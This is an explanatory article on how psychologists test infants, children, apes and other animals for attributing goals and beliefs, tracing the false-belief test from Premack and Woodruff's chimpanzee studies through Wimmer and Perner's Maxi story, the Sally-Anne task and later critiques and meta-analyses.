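# How infants, apes, birds, dogs and AI systems are tested for understanding goals and beliefs

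## What is the difference between explaining an action by a goal and by a belief?

Mindreading, which much of the literature calls "theory of mind", is the attribution of mental states to others, such as wanting a biscuit, having seen where the tin went, or believing that the tin is still in the cupboard. Human adults do it all day, mostly without noticing. Since the late 1970s, psychologists have tested whether infants too young to talk, chimpanzees and other apes, ravens, jays and dogs do it too, and in recent years they have also tested AI systems.

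The tests depend on a distinction that people blur in ordinary talk. Suppose Anna walks to the kitchen cupboard. We can explain this by saying that the biscuits are in there and she is going to get them. We can also say that she wants biscuits and believes they are in the cupboard. As long as the biscuits are there, both explanations give the same prediction, and mentioning her belief seems to add little. Now suppose her brother moved the tin to a shelf while she was out. Anna still walks to the cupboard, and since the biscuits are no longer there, we need her belief to explain why.

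A goal is the state of affairs that an action is for, which in this case is Anna having the tin in her hands. A desire is a state of Anna's mind in which she wants that to happen. A belief is also a state of her mind, in which she takes something to be true, and she may be mistaken. An observer can identify the goal of an action without considering anyone's mind, and much of the argument over infants and animals is about whether they ever do more than that.

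### One machine under three stances

Dennett (1971), a philosopher, asked in *Intentional Systems* how a person playing against a chess computer might predict its next move. The player could use the machine's physical state and the laws of nature to trace the effects of each input through the circuits. Dennett calls this the physical stance. It would work in principle, but the number of variables makes it hopeless in practice. People mostly use it for breakdowns, as when they predict that nothing will happen when you type because the machine isn't plugged in.

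From the design stance, the player ignores what the machine is made of and predicts its move by working out what its program would do in the current position. The prediction holds unless the machine malfunctions. People predict simpler objects this way all the time. Dennett (1981) points out in *True Believers* that almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

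A good chess program is too complicated for anyone to predict its moves from its design, even the people who wrote it. The player instead treats the computer as a rational opponent and works out its best move, given the aim of checkmate, the rules of chess and the information the machine has about the board. Predicting something by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires is called taking the intentional stance. Dennett thinks it is "a small step" from speaking of the machine's information and goals to speaking of its beliefs and desires. Unlike a prediction from the design stance, a prediction of the best move can be wrong even when the program is working perfectly, because the program may still play badly.

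The intentional stance is easy to adopt, and Dennett applies it to a mouse that can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, and also to thermostats, apple trees and lightning. In 1971 he thought it was misplaced to ask whether a chess computer really has beliefs, since the predictions are the same whether one says "beliefs" or "belief-analogues". By 1981 he held the stronger view that anything whose behavior the stance predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense. By his own account, this view had persuaded few people.

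Mindreading experiments can go ahead without settling that dispute, because they test whether a chimpanzee attributes beliefs to other chimpanzees, which is a separate question from whether it has beliefs itself.

### Beliefs about beliefs

In *Conditions of Personhood* (1976), Dennett distinguished orders of intentional system. A first-order system is one to which we ascribe beliefs and desires about the world. A second-order system is one to which we also ascribe beliefs and desires about beliefs and desires, its own or someone else's. For example, a dog needs to be only a first-order system to believe there is meat in the bowl, but it must be a second-order system to believe that its owner thinks there is meat in the bowl.

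Behaviour that seems to involve second-order states, such as a desire to change what someone believes, often doesn't. A dog that begs in front of its owner at supper time may want him to believe that it is hungry, or it may treat him as a machine that supplies supper in response to begging. Both explanations predict the begging equally well. Dennett chooses the second by applying Lloyd Morgan's canon, the principle that one should credit an animal with no more mind than its behaviour requires.

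Dennett had a harder case from a correspondent, Peter Ashley, whose dog was allowed to sleep in only one chair. One evening Ashley was sitting in it. The dog whimpered at him for a while, then went to the front door and scratched. Ashley got up to let her out, and she ran back and took the chair. If scratching is how this dog usually gets the door opened, she need only have learned that scratching brings Ashley to the door. Dennett makes this point after first presenting the story as a plausible case of higher-order thinking, in which the dog wants Ashley to believe, falsely, that she wants to go out. The simpler explanation relies on a behaviour rule, which is a link from observable cues to expected behaviour with no reference to mental states.

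Dennett still thought deception was the right place to look. An animal that gets another to act in a way that suits the real situation may be relying only on that situation. If the other's action makes sense only under a mistaken belief, it starts to look as if the animal is taking that belief into account. Dennett also wanted the trick to be new, since a familiar one could be a habit. He would have been more impressed if Ashley's dog had run to the window and growled at nothing.

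Even a striking display may not show that an animal understands beliefs. When a predator comes near a plover's nest on the ground, the plover will flap about as if its wing were broken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024) gives two possible explanations: the bird may want to lead the intruder away from the nest, or it may want the intruder to believe that it is injured. Only the second explanation involves mindreading, because it requires the plover to have a goal about what the intruder believes.

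### Why did the chicken cross the road?

Besides attributing beliefs or following a learned rule, an observer could explain an action by its goal. *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) introduces this third possibility with the riddle of why the chicken crossed the road. The answer "To get to the other side" gives only the goal, while "It wanted to be on the other side" attributes a desire to the chicken.

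"To get to the other side" and "because it wanted to get to the other side" explain why the chicken crossed the road in different ways, though they sound interchangeable. The first cites a state of affairs that comes after the crossing and makes it a sensible thing to do, while the second cites a wish the chicken had before it set off. The second therefore has the form of a causal explanation, like explaining a fire by a spark. Yet we don't check it as we would a claim about a spark, by asking whether the wish was needed to set the chicken's legs in motion. We ask whether wanting to be across would make it reasonable to cross, so the explanation by desire still relies on reasoning about goals.

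Csibra and Gergely argue that an action can be explained by its goal and the actual physical constraints, without attributing mental states to the agent. They call this the teleological stance. The explanation needs the action, the goal state and the relevant facts about the surroundings. It connects them by assuming the principle of rational action, which holds that an action serves a goal only if it is the most justifiable means available in the circumstances.

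A fence runs along part of a road, and a chicken walks around the end of it to cross. An observer can take the far side to be the chicken's goal, because the fence is in the way and so justifies the detour. If the fence is removed, the observer should now expect the chicken to go straight across. In both cases, the observer uses only the actual presence or absence of the fence and a possible future state of the chicken, without considering the chicken's mind.

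Suppose someone removes the fence at night, while the chicken is shut in its coop, and in the morning the chicken still walks round the place where the fence used to be. From the teleological stance, this makes no sense, because there is no obstacle and the detour wastes effort. The observer could drop the idea that the chicken was heading for the other side, or attribute the detour to habit. Or the observer could suppose that the chicken believes the fence is still there, which makes the detour rational again. Csibra and Gergely describe this last explanation as placing a fictional state of affairs in the agent's mind. The goal then becomes a desire and the constraints become beliefs, but the principle of rational action stays the same.

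They compare the step to the extension of the real numbers to the complex numbers. Nobody has to write out every real number with an imaginary part of zero, and nobody has to attribute a true belief when the facts will do. It follows that most everyday actions cannot show which stance an observer is taking, because most of the time agents are right about their surroundings. The extra step does bring a practical gain. An observer who deals only in goals and physical facts can change what others do only by changing the facts, for instance by putting up another fence. One who deals in beliefs and desires can also inform, promise and plead. (Csibra and Gergely further propose that children start with the teleological stance and build the attribution of beliefs out of it, which is a claim about development and needs evidence of its own.)

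### Knowing, seeing and believing

Besides beliefs, an observer might attribute seeing and knowing to an agent, and these states differ from beliefs in a way that matters a great deal for the design of tests. Seeing and knowing are factive, which means that an agent can see or know that something is the case only if it is. As Phillips and Norby write in *Factive Theory of Mind*, "There are no false seeings." Nagel (2017), in *Factive and non-factive mental state attribution*, also counts realising and noticing as factive, and counts thinking, hoping, assuming and believing as non-factive. For example, Alice can think she is late and be wrong, but she can't know she is late if she isn't.

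A true belief and a false one can explain an action in the same way. Suppose a woman watches a ball go into a basket and leaves the room, and someone then moves the ball to a box. Her belief that the ball is in the basket is the same as before and will still lead her to the basket, but it is now false. She no longer knows where the ball is, although nothing has happened to her.

Suppose an ape watches the same scene, with food in place of the ball. If the woman stays in the room and nobody moves the food, she and the ape both know that it is in the basket. If the ape expects her to go to the basket, the experimenter cannot tell whether it attributed knowledge to her. The ape may instead have used its own knowledge of where the food is and assumed that anyone who wants food goes to where it is. Tests of whether an animal attributes desires have a similar weakness, because two competing animals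 often want the same thing.

Once someone moves the food from the basket to the box behind the woman's back, the ape knows it is in the box, but the woman believes it is still in the basket. An ape that expects her to go to the basket cannot be relying only on its own knowledge of where the food is. The false-belief test uses this reasoning to check whether a subject expects an agent to act on what the agent wrongly believes, rather than on what the subject knows. The test came out of philosophers' comments on a 1978 paper about a chimpanzee.

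Phillips and Norby accept the reasoning but object to how the field applied it. They argue that a mindreader has to track another's view of the world and keep it separate from its own, and that false belief is only one case that requires this. Nagel gives the example of a man who can see into a box when an observer cannot. The observer can judge that the man knows what is in the box without knowing what it is. With a secret, the observer knows something the other person doesn't.

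They seem right that false belief is not necessary for the separation. But it has the advantage of giving experimenters a definite prediction. An agent with a false belief should go to one particular wrong place, whereas an ignorant agent might go anywhere.

Explaining an action by a belief also requires more of the observer. Dennett's rule of thumb for the intentional stance is to credit an agent with the relevant truths that its experience has made available. To attribute a false belief, the observer must also have followed the particular events that produced it. deAlwis (2025), in *SSPP 2025*, describes a view on which attributing factive states, such as knowledge, is fast, easy and early to develop, while attributing non-factive ones, such as belief, is slow and late. One proposed reason is that an observer attributing knowledge can link the other mind to its own picture of the world,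 without building a second one. If that is right, an observer that fails a false-belief test may still understand a good deal about seeing and knowing.

### Testing subjects who cannot speak

A four-year-old can say where Anna will look for the biscuits, but an infant or an ape can't, so experimenters have to use its behaviour to infer where it expects her to look.

In a looking-time test, researchers infer an expectation from longer looking at events that violate it. *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) traces the method to a 1985 experiment on hidden objects. Infants first watched a screen swing repeatedly through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until their looking dropped to a set level, a decline called habituation. The experimenters then put a box in the screen's path. In one test event, the screen swung up, hid the box and stopped at 120 degrees,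 where it reached the box. In the other, it swung through the full 180 degrees, as though the box had vanished.

The infants had already grown bored with the full swing, so if they preferred whatever was newest, they should look longer at the short swing. Longer looking at the full swing would suggest that they expected the box to stop the screen. As a control, the experimenters put the box out of the screen's path, where a full swing was physically possible. A test about agents has the same form, but one of the two events shows a person acting against the goal or belief that the infant may have attributed to her.

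Researchers who use the violation-of-expectation method assume that infants look longer because an expectation was violated and they are searching for an explanation. They often call this surprise, although infants seldom make a surprised face, and the word means only that the infant has detected the violation. Paulus (2022), in *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?*, thinks this assumes too much and that psychologists should drop the method. He objects less to simpler measures. If a newborn looks longer at one of two faces, researchers need only conclude that it can tell them apart. Habituation studies also require an assumption about the infant's memory. Tests that show a story require the assumption that the infant picked out the features the experimenter cared about, although the scene contains many others and no set of controls could cover them all. Infants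 who have not finished taking in a display may also prefer it to a new one, which makes the direction of a looking preference hard to interpret.

Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defend the method as an important tool for infant research. Margoni and colleagues also defend it, but grant that lower-level processes can also drive looking and that researchers must weigh such explanations for each finding. The interpretation therefore depends mostly on the control conditions. A long look shows that an event stood out for the infant, but to learn why, researchers have to compare that event with others that differ from it in the relevant respect.

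Anticipatory looking means looking at the place where an agent is about to act. It lets the experimenter record a prediction while the event is still going on. According to Elsner and Adam (2021), in *Infants' Goal Prediction for Simple Action Events*, the infant must form a model of the state the action will lead to, then look away from the moving agent before the outcome is visible.

*A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (Kampis, Kármán and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical procedure. A woman sits behind a panel with two windows, each above a closed box. A puppet puts a ball in one of the boxes while she watches. The windows light up and a sound plays, and 2.75 seconds after these signals start, she reaches through the window above the ball. An eye tracker records which window the infant looks at first in that interval. Researchers can also use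 its data to calculate the time spent looking at the correct window as a share of the time spent on both, where 0.5 means no preference.

The method's weakness is that it relies on infants to predict the agent's action without being asked. This is one reason for starting with familiarisation trials, which show the infant what the agent is after and how the events are timed. Experimenters also use these trials to check whether infants anticipate the action. In the procedure that Kampis and colleagues describe, the main analysis includes only infants who looked to the correct side on the second familiarisation trial. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues argue in *Action Anticipation Based on an Agent's Epistemic State in Toddlers and Adults* that test trials mean little unless subjects anticipate above chance in familiarisation. If a child does not look ahead even when the agent's beliefs play no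 part, the test cannot show whether the child can track beliefs.

The remaining measures use deliberate action. In a helping test, an adult needs something, and the experimenter watches whether the child's help fits what the adult knows or believes. The child might hand over one of several objects, or point to something that has been moved out of the adult's sight. The experimenter must assume that the child wants to help and understands what the adult wants. Very young infants can do little of this, so they may fail only because they can't perform the actions.

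In a choice test, the subject picks between options that differ in what someone else can see or knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version in which a chimpanzee can beg for food from either of two people, only one of whom can see the food. The other may have a bucket over her head. A chimpanzee that understands seeing should beg from the person who can see. Critics object that chimpanzees compete for food more often than they share it, that they had to learn the begging gesture for the experiment, and that they may not know that a human can't see through a bucket.

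## How did a paper about a chimpanzee lead to the false-belief test?

The phrase "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff's 1978 paper "Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?", about Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee at the University of Pennsylvania. They called the ability to attribute mental states to others a theory because we can't observe those states directly, and because assuming they exist lets us predict what others will do.

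The paper came out in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, a journal that prints commentaries alongside its main articles. Two psychologists later based the false-belief test on suggestions that three philosophers made in their commentaries.

### Sarah watches television

In the 1920s, Wolfgang Köhler published studies in which he put fruit out of chimpanzees' reach and watched how they got it. Premack and Woodruff wanted to know how a chimpanzee would interpret somebody else facing the same problem. They made four thirty-second tapes of a man in a cage like Sarah's trying to get some bananas. The bananas hung from the ceiling in one tape and lay outside the bars in the other three, where they were simply too far away, behind a box that blocked his reach, or behind a box loaded with cement blocks. Premack and Woodruff also photographed him solving each problem, by stepping onto a box, reaching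 out with a rod, pushing the box aside or lifting the blocks off.

Sarah was used to being tested. She had lived in the laboratory since before her first birthday, and her trainers had taught her a simple visual language. She had also watched a lot of commercial television. On each trial, her trainer played a tape, paused it near the end, gave her two photographs in a cardboard box and left the room so that he couldn't give the answer away. Sarah put the photograph she chose next to the television and rang a bell. The trainer came back and told her whether she was right.

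The chimpanzee was right on 21 of 24 trials. Her three mistakes were on her first three tries at the problem with the cement blocks, and she got the next three right. Premack and Woodruff suspected that an animal as strong as a chimpanzee doesn't see why anyone would unload a box before moving it. She was right from the first trial on the other three problems, so she can't have learned those answers from the trainer's feedback.

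The next four problems had nothing to do with food. The actor struggled to get out of a locked cage, shivered beside a heater that had gone out, tried to play an unplugged phonograph, or tried to wash the floor with a hose that he had not attached to the tap. Sarah chose the key, the burning paper wick, the plugged-in cord and the attached hose without a mistake. Premack and Woodruff then made the choice harder by offering versions of the same object, such as an intact, a twisted and a broken key, or a wick that was unlit, lit or burnt out. This time she made one mistake, choosing the twisted key. They blamed it on having shrunk the photographs to save money. (Their text gives this as one error in twelve choices, but a correction printed at the end of the paper changes twelve to eight.)

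### What was Sarah doing?

Sarah might have looked for a photograph with the same objects in it as the tape. Premack and Woodruff prevented this in the first set by putting the man, the bananas, the box and everything else in every photograph. Matching objects would not explain her choosing a key in the second set, because a key looks nothing like a man rattling the bars of a cage.

Sarah might instead have recognised the beginning of a familiar sequence and picked the photograph that completed it. Premack and Woodruff called this the associationist explanation and admitted that they couldn't rule it out for the first set, since Sarah had often reached or climbed for things herself. The second set doesn't seem to help much in ruling it out. Sarah had never lit a heater or plugged in a phonograph, but she had routinely watched her trainers do both. Premack and Woodruff were impressed that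 she had picked out the important steps without anyone pointing to them. Still, a chimpanzee that has often seen someone put a burning wick to a cold heater could choose the wick without considering what the man in the tape wants.

Premack and Woodruff favored the explanation that Sarah thought the man wanted the bananas and knew how to get them. They also considered empathy, meaning that she imagined being in his position and chose what she would do herself. In their view, an empathetic chimpanzee attributes a purpose to the man but infers nothing about his knowledge.

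If Sarah only imagined herself in the cage, her choices shouldn't depend on who was in it. So they taped the banana problems with two actors, her favourite trainer, Keith, and an acquaintance she showed no affection for, whom they called Bill. She could choose a photograph of a good outcome or a bad one, such as the man lying on the floor under the cement blocks. She chose the good outcome eight times out of eight for Keith, but only twice out of eight for Bill.

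Some of Sarah's choices turned out to reflect a liking for particular photographs. When Premack and Woodruff added photographs of mishaps unrelated to the problem on the tape, she chose these for three of Bill's seven bad outcomes. They then offered her only photographs of mishaps that she liked about equally. With Bill on the screen, she chose a mishap on ten of twelve trials, and nine of the ten fitted the problem.

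These results count against empathy, but they also make the first experiment harder to interpret. If Sarah picked disasters for Bill because she enjoyed them, she may have picked solutions for Keith because she liked to see him get his bananas, without predicting anything. Premack and Woodruff acknowledged that she could have been choosing what she thought the man would do, what he should do, or what she would like to see him do.

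Premack and Woodruff tried to find out whether Sarah, the chimpanzee, attributes different knowledge to different people. They filmed a four-year-old girl and a woman doing the same six tasks, such as remembering which container hid an apple. Sarah chose the correct solution five times out of six for each of them. Premack and Woodruff realised afterwards that children of four and a half can do all six tasks, so Sarah had no reason to expect the girl to do worse. They still had no case in which Sarah's choices depended on what somebody knew.

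Premack and Woodruff's work with four younger chimpanzees came closer. Each chimpanzee saw which of two containers held food but couldn't reach it, and a trainer who didn't know had to guess from the animal's behaviour. One trainer handed over any food he found, while another kept it. Over nearly two years, two of the four chimpanzees learned to direct the selfish trainer to the empty container. Premack and Woodruff called this "lying" for convenience, but said they would need to know what the animals thought the trainer knew. A chimpanzee could also learn to misdirect him because it lost food whenever it directed him to the right container.

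Premack and Woodruff guessed that apes would attribute wants and purposes more readily than knowledge. They considered the possibility that a chimpanzee predicts what others will do without any reference to minds, and replied that "he is not intelligent enough to be a behaviorist." They were assuming that an explanation that refers to minds is the simpler one for the chimpanzee.

### Sneaky Pete and the two pots

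*Beliefs about Beliefs* (1978), Dennett's commentary on the paper, proposed a test with a locker full of bananas. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, chimpanzees watch an experimenter open the locker with a key and leave the key in Box A. They then watch another person, "Sneaky Pete", move the key to Box B. If the chimpanzees attribute beliefs, they should expect the returning experimenter to look in Box A, even though they know the key is in Box B.

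Pete's trick makes a person's belief differ from what an observer can see. Sarah's tests didn't do this, because nobody in her tapes was mistaken about anything. She could see for herself whatever she thought the man knew about his cage.

Dennett wanted the trick to be new, as with Ashley's dog. A chimpanzee that has seen Pete at work many times could learn where people go after his visits, and one that has earned rewards for some response to the scene needs only to believe that the response brings a reward. The locker and key can be familiar, but the animal's response to the switch must be one it could not have learned through training. Because the trick is new only the first time, an experimenter who follows Dennett gets very few trials from each animal, whereas Sarah had six with each of her first tapes.

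It also isn't obvious how a chimpanzee would show what it expects, but Dennett's other example suggests a way. Small children at a Punch and Judy show squeal with delight as Punch gets ready to throw a box over a cliff. Punch thinks Judy is still inside, but the children saw her get out while his back was turned. Dennett took their excitement as very good evidence that they understand Punch's mistake, even if they couldn't explain it. He wondered whether chimpanzees would also get excited at a show about something that mattered to them. According to *An Intellectualist Fossil*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Neurodiving with Dennett as the guest, he got the idea from an Italian puppet show he watched in 1964.

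Gilbert Harman suggested a simpler test. One chimpanzee watches another see a banana go into one of two opaque pots. While the second chimpanzee is distracted, someone moves the banana to the other pot. Harman thought that if the first chimpanzee expects the second to reach into the original pot, the first seems to have a conception of mere belief, as opposed to knowledge. Because the banana itself moves, the first chimpanzee doesn't have to work out why anyone would want a key.

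### Did Bennett ask for false beliefs?

In *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, Jonathan Bennett (1978) first objected to the idea that an empathetic chimpanzee could attribute a purpose to the man while making no inference about what he knows. Suppose the man jumps up and down under the bananas. Sarah can conclude that he wants them only if she assumes he has noticed them. If he thought the cage was empty, he might be jumping to keep warm. An action is also evidence of what someone believes only given some assumption about what he wants. Bennett concluded that an observer who goes by behaviour has to infer beliefs and desires together, and that Premack and Woodruff were therefore wrong to guess that apes could attribute motives first and knowledge later.

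This seems right if the observer is attributing desires. But an ape that took the teleological stance would identify Keith's goal from where the bananas actually are, without attributing any knowledge to him. That is fairly close to what Premack and Woodruff had in mind. Either way, Bennett is right to warn that experimenters can't interpret the result if they vary what an agent knows but ignore what the subject thinks the agent wants.

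Bennett also asked what Sarah thought her task was. To get the results Premack and Woodruff wanted, she would have to think she was predicting what the man would do in the first experiment and expressing her own preferences in the one with Bill. Premack and Woodruff were planning a further experiment in which Sarah would watch someone viewing a tape of a man trapped in a cage with a lion approaching, and would choose the ending that the viewer would choose. There she would have to predict someone else's preference, and Bennett was "not optimistic."

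Bennett suggested giving the chimpanzee a stake in the outcome instead. The experimenters would first show her that a partner wants the same things as she does and will cooperate to get them. They would then set up coordination problems, in which her best choice depends on what the partner will do. Bennett admitted that he couldn't fill in the details, but one could imagine a task in which the chimpanzee gets fruit only if she waits at whichever of two hatches her partner opens. If the partner has missed a change to the hatches, the chimpanzee should wait at the one the partner will open, even if she would have chosen the other herself. Where she waited for the fruit would reveal her prediction, so the experimenters wouldn't have to guess what she thought a photograph was for.

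This leaves open when such a prediction shows an understanding of beliefs. Bennett asked why Sarah couldn't have reached her predictions by "purely behavioural computations", without considering the man's state of mind. He wasn't sure he understood Premack and Woodruff's objections to associationism, but he offered what he thought was the best answer available to them. On this answer, we may credit Sarah with beliefs about beliefs only if reaching her predictions would be extremely complex without them and fairly simple with them. He couldn't tell whether her tests met this standard because he didn't know what she had to go on, including what she might have learned about heaters over ten years.

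So he recommended testing what she thinks a person knows about a particular situation. Experimenters could ask whether she thinks the man knows that this heater is unplugged, rather than whether she thinks he knows that heaters need plugging in. They could then control her evidence, for example by letting her see someone turn a key while the man isn't looking, or sneak a box away after a screen has hidden it from him.

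The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits all three philosophers with recommending false beliefs, and with the worry that an animal could pass by consulting its own state of mind whenever the other animal shares it. That is a fair summary of Dennett and Harman, but it fits Bennett less well. He never uses the phrase "false belief" in his commentary, and he doesn't raise the worry about shared states. In his coordination problems he even wants the chimpanzee and her partner to have the same desires, so that the experimenters know which desires she is attributing. He offers his examples of the key and the box as ways to vary the chimpanzee's evidence about what the man knows. The man would have a false belief if he assumed that nothing had changed, but the examples could also serve Bennett's purpose if the man had no idea where the box was.

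The difference matters because a false belief doesn't automatically meet Bennett's standard. In Harman's test, a chimpanzee could predict the reach into the original pot from a behaviour rule such as "others look for food where they last saw it go". That rule is hardly complex. To make the behavioural route as daunting as Bennett wanted, experimenters would have to vary many features of the situation and find that the chimpanzee copes with all of them. (Critics of later animal experiments pressed a more general version of this difficulty, the logical problem.)

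### Maxi's chocolate

When the commentaries appeared, two Austrian psychologists, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner, were about to study how children understand stories of deception. Perner had written his doctoral thesis on children's decisions under risk. His supervisor in Toronto was Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician known for his work on the prisoner's dilemma. In one study, each child had two carts and pushed one forward to collect treats from the point where it met another child's cart, so the result depended on both children's choices. This was quite close to what Bennett wanted for chimpanzees. But game theory assumes that players have options, preferences and expectations, and Jean Piaget's work on child development had made Perner more interested in how children acquire such concepts.

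The interest in deception came from one of Wimmer's projects. Researchers in artificial intelligence were also studying it, and in 1978 two of them published an analysis of the plots and counterplots in *Hansel and Gretel*. Perner credits the philosophers with the idea of testing whether someone understands false beliefs, and Bloom and German (2000) likewise trace the false-belief task to the philosophers' reasoning. Perner and Wimmer noticed that deceiving someone means giving them a false belief, and switched from refining their deception stories to designing a test of false belief.

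Wimmer and Perner published the test in 1983, in a paper whose title also begins with "Beliefs about beliefs". In its best-known story, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother uses a little of it in a cake and puts the rest in a green cupboard. Maxi comes back, wanting his chocolate. The experimenter asks the child being tested where Maxi will look for it.

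The story is more like Harman's pots than Dennett's locker, since the thing Maxi wants gets moved. It also solves the problem of how subjects can show what they expect, because a child can understand the question and point to a cupboard.

The children were between three and nine, and each heard two stories of this kind. According to the summary in *Theory of Mind*, an entry in PsychTable's online catalogue of psychological traits, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the original place in both stories. 57% of the four- to six-year-olds did, as did 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds.

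A child might give the wrong answer because she has forgotten where Maxi left the chocolate. Wimmer and Perner found that four- to six-year-olds who answered wrongly had also forgotten the original place in only about 20% of cases. Most of the time, then, they remembered the fact they needed but didn't use it to predict what he would do. Experimenters have since routinely asked a memory question about the object's original location and a reality question about its current one. The reality question checks that the child followed the move, because a child who missed it would have no reason to think the character's belief was false. *What do four-year-olds have in common with Frege?* (Counihan, 2002) describes using both questions with Dutch preschoolers, who watched an episode of *Bob the Builder* in which a scarecrow takes Bob's ladder.

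The original stories also continued after the first question. The child heard that the main character wanted either to deceive a rival about where the object was or to tell a friend the truth, and had to say where he would send that person. Maxi thinks the chocolate is in the blue cupboard, so he should name the green one, where it actually is, to deceive a rival, and the blue one, which is empty, to help a friend. Children who had predicted his search correctly got this right 85% of the time, whatever their age. This is better evidence than the first answer alone, because a child who has only learned that people look where they left things has no obvious way to work out that Maxi will accidentally tell the truth when he tries to lie.

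Wimmer and Perner told another group of children a story in which two characters had conflicting goals and one of them said something that served his own. The children had to infer for themselves that he planned to deceive. Four- to five-year-olds recognised the remark as a lie 28% of the time, compared with 94% for five- to six-year-olds. Wimmer and Perner concluded that the ability to relate one person's beliefs to another's emerges and becomes established between the ages of about four and six. Other researchers soon adapted the task, most famously into a story about two dolls called Sally and Anne.

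### Dennett's complaint

Dennett was not pleased with how this turned out. According to Neurodiving, the puppet show had given him two ideas, and psychologists took up only one, using false beliefs as the test. They ignored his other idea, that experimenters should look for spontaneous reactions such as laughter. He thought verbal questions would make the results impossible to interpret.

"Impossible" seems too strong, because Wimmer and Perner's memory check and their follow-up about the rival and the friend both help to narrow down why a child answered as she did. But a child who fails may still have misunderstood the question, even if she can point to a cupboard instead of naming it. Children also laugh at Punch for many reasons, so an experimenter who used laughter as evidence would still need to compare a show in which Punch is mistaken with one in which he isn't.

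Moll, Kane and McGowan (2016) made such a comparison by showing puppet shows to three-year-olds, the age at which children usually fail Maxi's test, and recording signs of suspense such as a furrowed brow or a bitten lip. The children showed more suspense when a character approached the scene with a false belief than with a true one. In a second experiment, they also showed more suspense when the character had a false belief than when the character was merely ignorant, so they weren't just reacting to a lack of information. Moll and colleagues take the suspense as a sign that the children anticipated the character's surprise and disappointment. They describe the understanding behind it as implicit, so a three-year-old might dread Maxi's discovery and still say that he will look in the green cupboard.

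## What does passing the false-belief test show?

Two years after Wimmer and Perner published Maxi's story, three psychologists in London shortened it and used it to test whether autistic children attribute beliefs. Most researchers now treat their version as standard.

### Sally's marble

In *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) acted out the story with two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to her own box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks where Sally will look for her marble. A child passes by pointing to the basket. The experimenter also asked memory and reality questions and checked that the child knew which doll was which. On a second trial, the marble went into the experimenter's pocket, which gave the child three places to point to.

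Each child's verbal mental age is the age at which a typical child gets the same score on a vocabulary test.

| Group | Children | Mean age | Mean verbal mental age | Passed both trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic | 20 | 11 years 11 months | 5 years 5 months | 4 (20%) |
| Down's syndrome | 14 | 10 years 11 months | 2 years 11 months | 12 (86%) |
| Typically developing | 27 | 4 years 5 months | not measured | 23 (85%) |

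All 61 children answered every memory and reality question correctly. The sixteen autistic children who failed always pointed to where the marble really was, including the pocket on the second trial, so they weren't guessing or sticking to one spot. The children with Down's syndrome had lower mental ages but mostly passed, which suggested that general intellectual disability couldn't explain the failures. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith concluded that autistic children as a group have a specific inability to represent mental states. They thought this inability might also explain why autistic children do so little pretend play.

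Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith's paper had already described autistic children as lacking a "theory of mind", and Baron-Cohen later popularised the term "mindblindness" in a 1995 book of that name. Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019), in *Empirical Failures of the Claim*, reviewed the evidence and found that difficulty with mindreading tests is neither unique to autistic people nor universal among them. Some of the original findings had failed to replicate. Different mindreading tests often didn't correlate with one another, and scores on them didn't account for autistic traits, empathy or how people got on socially. If that is right, a low score can't explain social difficulties in the way Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith intended.

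Another objection is that autistic and non-autistic people may each have difficulty understanding the other. According to *Beyond the Core-Deficit Hypothesis in Developmental Disorders* (2020), autistic people's apparent deficits may apply only to understanding people who are not autistic. Durham University's *Autistic people are not mind blind* (2026) describes a related approach that treats failures of communication as mismatches between two styles of thinking. LaCroix (2023), in *Autism and the Pseudoscience of Mind*, goes further and calls the whole line of research pseudoscience. A commentary on his argument, *Do autistic people have degrees of disability in ‘theory of mind’?*, cites many meta-analyses to defend an average difference between autistic and other people.

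Much of what the critics say could be true even if autistic people do worse on the test on average. Four of the twenty autistic children tested in the original 1985 study passed, so even those results never supported a claim about all autistic people.

### 178 studies

By the late 1990s, psychologists had tried so many versions of the test that reviewers were drawing opposite conclusions from the same literature. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled 178 studies with 591 conditions. Some tests used stories about moved objects, and others used containers with unexpected contents. In one container test, a child opens a crayon box, finds sweets inside, and has to say what someone who has never looked inside will think it contains.

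Their main analysis gave a simple curve for age. If *p* is the proportion of correct answers, then

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −3.96 + 0.09 × age in months.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. It is zero at 44 months, when children are right half the time. A year later they are right about 75% of the time. At 30 months, the youngest age in the data, they are wrong roughly four times in five. Up to 41 months children do significantly worse than chance, so they expect Maxi to go where the chocolate is, rather than being confused or guessing.

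Children did equally well whether the test used moved objects or unexpected contents, whether it used dolls or real people, and whether it asked where someone would look or what he thought. They also found it as hard to report their own earlier false belief about the crayon box as to predict someone else's.

Four changes did help. At 44 months, a child who would otherwise be right half the time is right 66% of the time if the experimenter says the move is a trick on Maxi, or if the child moves the chocolate herself. This rises to 68% if someone eats the chocolate. Stating or picturing Maxi's belief helps about as much. Asking where he will look *first* helped only the older children. Scores also varied by country. When American children were right 50% of the time, Australian children were right 69% of the time and Japanese children 40%, although scores rose with age at much the same rate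 everywhere.

### Do three-year-olds lack the concept?

Psychologists distinguish a child's competence (what she understands) from her performance (what she shows on a particular test). Some think three-year-olds lack the competence because they don't yet have a concept of belief as something that can misrepresent the world. Others think three-year-olds have the concept but the test keeps them from showing it. A child might think the question is about where Maxi will look after he finds the first cupboard empty. She might lose track of the story. Or she might be unable to inhibit the urge to point to where she knows the chocolate is.

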